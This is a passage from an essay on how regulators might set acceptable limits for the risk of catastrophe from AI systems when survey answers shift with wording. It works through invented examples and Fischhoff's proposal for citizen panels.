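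Disch distinguishes leadership from manipulation. Her example of manipulation is American and British leaders staging a search for weapons to make the Iraq war look legitimate when they had already decided to invade. A company would be doing the same if it decided to release a dangerous system and then commissioned a favourably worded survey to claim public consent. But her test is for pretence, so an honest pollster whose answer scale happened to make high risks look normal would pass it. Objections also have to come early enough, because voters could not reverse a catastrophe the way they could have reversed the policy on petrol if it had disappointed them.

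Standing gives authority to people's decisions, but a survey answer is not a decision. The Australian respondents had no mandate to set a limit for anyone else, and they might have answered differently if their answers had been binding. This reply therefore supports the authority of referendums, elected governments and panels with an official role more than that of polls. A poll can still be evidence of what people would decide, but it is weak evidence if its result depends heavily on the wording, because the result of a referendum might depend on the ballot question in the same way.

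### When a range is enough

The fourth step is the weakest. A regulator may not need a single limit, because several conflicting limits can all lead to the same decision.

Suppose a regulator randomly gives people one of four versions of a question about the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept from an AI system. The versions differ in number format and in whether the starting figure is high or low. All figures below are invented.

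| Version of the question | Median limit | System A, estimated risk 2% | System B, estimated risk 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, high starting figure | 1% | Too dangerous | Acceptable |
| Percentage, low starting figure | 0.2% | Too dangerous | Acceptable |
| "1 in X", high starting figure | 1 in 5,000 | Too dangerous | Too dangerous |
| "1 in X", low starting figure | 1 in 1 million | Too dangerous | Too dangerous |

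The limits differ by a factor of 10,000, but the estimated risk of system A is above all of them, so the regulator can conclude that most people would reject it without knowing which version of the question is best. With system B, two versions lead to approval and two to refusal, so the choice of question determines the policy, and Bartels's objection holds only for this system.

The verdict on system A has three weaknesses. First, it depends on the risk estimate. If the true risk were as low as the sceptical forecasters thought, system A would be in the same position as system B. Second, it covers only the wordings that the regulator tried, and a fifth version might produce a median of 3%. Third, a majority against the system under each wording does not guarantee that most people would reject it under all of them. If 70% of people reject it under one wording and 60% under another, as few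 as 30% might reject it under both. To find out how many would, researchers would have to give the same people several versions.

For system B, the regulator could look for faults in the questions. If tests showed that many people had misread the "1 in X" format, it could drop the two versions that used it, and the answers to both remaining versions would favour approval. But a regulator who wanted to approve the system would have a motive for finding that fault. The regulator should therefore publish its grounds for dropping a version before anyone sees the results.

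The regulator could instead adopt a rule for disagreements, such as refusing any system that is too dangerous under at least one version. One argument for this rule is that people can end a delay but can't undo a catastrophe. Delay also does harm, since some people would die waiting for cures. The survey can't settle how to weigh these harms, so the regulator would have to defend the rule openly as its own judgment. A third option is to have the developer make the system safer first. If the risk fell below one in a million, the answers to all four versions would support approval.

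How often a regulator faces a case like system B depends on how unstable the limits are. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people who first considered paying $5 to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills offered an average of $20, while those who first considered $400 offered $143. If limits on AI risk moved by the same factor of seven, they might run from 0.1% to 0.7%, and the wording would matter only for systems with a risk in that narrow range. If they moved as much as the college graduates' estimates of extinction by AI did, most of the systems a regulator considered might fall between the lowest and highest limits.

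### When an ordering is enough

People whose limits change may still rank some options in a stable order. Sugden illustrates this with Joe, who can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. When Joe is unhappy he values the ticket at more than £11, and when he is happy he values it at less than £9. If he buys it when unhappy and sells it when happy, he ends up with no ticket and £2 less than he started with. Whether he wants the ticket depends on his mood, but in either mood he would rather have kept the £2.

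Sugden calls one outcome unambiguously better than another if the person would rank it higher under every preference they might have. By this standard, a government that licensed a dangerous AI system after one poll and withdrew the licence after another, before anyone had benefited, would do unambiguously worse than one that never licensed it. Whatever risk limit people favoured, they would have borne the risk for nothing. Sugden defends Joe's freedom to buy and sell as he likes, but Joe's change of mind cost him only £2.

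An ordering can also settle choices between policies. If a majority preferred the Australian survey's ten-year delay under every reasonable wording, a government could rule out going ahead immediately. To find out whether ten years was enough, it would have to ask people about further options, such as a longer delay with a lower risk.

Kahneman and colleagues suggested a way to turn a ranking into a number. For environmental damage, they proposed a small set of imaginary cases, from minor to severe, that the public ranks consistently. Experts and politicians would agree on a sum of money for each. When a real spill occurred, survey respondents would say where it belonged among the imaginary cases, and its place would determine the damages. Experts would also help with matters that laypeople tend to neglect, such as how long the harm lasts.

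Regulators could do something similar for AI. Suppose they had set limits of one in a million a year for an industrial accident that kills 1,000 people and one in a billion a year for an escaped virus that kills a million. If the public thought an AI system needed a stricter limit than the accident but a looser one than the virus, its limit would fall between the two. The public would rank the risks and officials would set the numbers, since each group can probably do its part consistently.

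But this method gives the public no say over whether the whole scale is too lax. Its rankings may also be less reliable than the seabird and jury research suggests. People agreed less about how much safer familiar activities should be than about which were risky. In the study of two highway safety programmes, even the order in which people ranked the programmes depended on the method used.

### If experts are unstable too

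Defenders of lay judgment also reply with the parity argument. Doctors, forensic clinicians and moral philosophers change their answers when the wording changes too, so if instability disqualifies the public, it also disqualifies these experts.

The reply that experts' answers are also unstable works against anyone who wants experts to set the limit because the public's answers are unstable, but it doesn't make the public's answers any better. Someone who accepts all four steps of the sceptical argument could apply them to experts too and conclude that nobody's limit has authority.

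Expert and lay answers may also not be equally unstable. The doctors in Geneva did no better than patients, but the dealers in sports memorabilia did better than non-dealers. No one has asked AI researchers and the public for their acceptable-risk levels in the same two formats, so we don't know whose limits would change more.

More stable answers would not necessarily be more useful to a regulator. Suppose that experts' limits varied tenfold with the wording, from 1% to 10%, while the public's varied ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to 1%, as in the table above. If the estimated risk were 2%, it would exceed the public's limit under every wording, so the public's answers would all lead to refusal. The experts' answers would conflict, because 2% is above their lowest limit and below their highest.

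Giving stable answers would not in itself entitle experts to decide for everyone else. Bartels, despite his doubts about public opinion, does not grant them that right. In The Monkey Cage's *Unequal Democracy Roundtable* (2010), he replied to a critic who thought governments might serve poor people better by ignoring what they said they wanted. Bartels had found that affluent voters were, if anything, more short-sighted than poor ones when judging a government's record, and that people who paid more attention to politics were sometimes more likely to deny inconvenient facts. He concluded that the views of well-informed people were not an acceptable substitute for those of other citizens. He also thought a government should respond equally to all its citizens, even if the results were somewhat worse, because doing so shows respect for their equal worth.

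### Fischhoff's citizen panels

Fischhoff rejected both polls and expert opinion as ways to settle which risks are acceptable, and in 1994 he proposed an alternative.

He thought asking everyone about every technology would be impossible, and that people who had to form an opinion on all of them would have no time to think carefully about any. Many effects are also too indirect for most people to trace. A factory that spends less on safety, for example, may pay higher wages or stay in a town it would otherwise have left. And people who knew a technology needed their consent could hold out for more than they thought the risk was worth.

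Experts' guesses about what the public wants were no better. Risk professionals disagree about it and have too little contact with the public to know. Fischhoff also suspected these experts might report what they would want in the public's place, or what they would like the public to want.

He proposed separating the value judgment from the technical one. A random sample of citizens would act as a kind of jury, with enough time and help to develop stable views, and would write general rules about which exchanges of risk for benefit are acceptable. Scientists would then estimate the risks and benefits of each technology, and officials would apply the rules to those estimates in three stages:

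- **Screening** finds the people whose risk is too small to matter.
- **Balancing** checks whether everyone else gets enough benefit for the risk they bear.
- **Adjusting** deals with matters that the rules leave out, such as fairness. A regulator might demand more compensation for risks in poor communities, for example.

Under Fischhoff's rule, a technology would pass only if its benefits outweighed its risks for every member of society. A landfill that makes a town slightly better off and its neighbours miserable can pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses across people. Fischhoff's rule would also require the landfill's benefits to outweigh its risks for the neighbours.

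Fischhoff thought the jury did not need to produce an exact number, as long as its members' trade-offs all fell within a range that led to the same decision. The verdict on system A rests on this reasoning. He wanted interviewers to balance biases against each other instead of trying to avoid them altogether, and he did not claim that their questioning would be neutral.

One difficulty is deciding whose values count. Fischhoff realised that a technology could never satisfy people who would do almost anything to avoid a risk, so he required it to satisfy only people with "reasonable" values. He suggested possibly leaving out an equal share of the most cautious and the most tolerant people. Suppose 10 members of a jury of 100 would accept no risk of an AI catastrophe, 20 would accept 1 in 10,000, and 70 would accept 3%. If the 10 most cautious and 10 most tolerant members were left out, the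 limit would be 1 in 10,000, because the technology has to satisfy everyone who remains.

| Members left out at each end | Limit that applies |
|---|---|
| 5 | Zero |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 | 3% |

If the estimated risk were 2%, AI would pass only under the last rule. The jury's values are the same in every row, so the decision depends on who defines "reasonable".

Fischhoff also suggested calling people unreasonably cautious if they take a larger risk to avoid a smaller one, such as risking malnutrition to avoid traces of pesticide. By that test, someone who refused an AI system that would prevent more deaths than it risked might be unreasonable. But she may be objecting to companies gambling with other people's lives without their consent, which is not a mistake about safety.

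Officials would also influence the result because Fischhoff wanted the regulator to decide which considerations citizens could legally take into account, and the citizens to decide only how much weight each deserved. A regulator could exclude dread, or the concentration of power in a few companies, and so permit a system that the same jury would otherwise have rejected. Sunstein and Thaler's point about neutrality applies here too. Fischhoff's partial remedy was to keep two sets of accounts, one for the permitted considerations and one for all of them, which would at least let outsiders see what difference the exclusions made.

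Fischhoff's basic rule also has each person judge a technology only by what it does to her, which suits a factory better than a global catastrophe. Bostrom's calculation implies that someone who cared only about living longer should accept up to a 33% chance of death for 20 extra years, yet half of the Australians refused a 1% risk. Those who refused may have been thinking of their children, strangers or humanity's future. Fischhoff allowed for concern about other people, including future generations, only at the adjusting stage. For a risk of extinction, that concern could easily be the main consideration.

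The technical half of the procedure is no easier. Fischhoff wanted the rules to say how confident scientists must be, perhaps 95%, that a technology's benefits outweigh its risks. Even after long discussion, the concerned forecasters' estimate of the risk from AI was more than 100 times the sceptics'. With estimates that far apart, a strict confidence requirement could rule out AI under almost any limit the jury chose, while a lax one could allow it.

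Fischhoff intended the procedure's result to be a presumption that people could dispute. He thought people legitimately care about how decisions are made as well as what is decided, and that an analysis would make conflicts worse if governments used it in place of an acceptable political process. The developers of a technology that failed would have to improve it or explain why it deserved an exception, and opponents of one that passed would have to explain why it should meet a stricter standard. System A's estimated risk is above the limit under every wording, so the burden would fall on its developer. For system B, the jury's answers would favour neither side, and elected officials would have to make the decision and be accountable for it.
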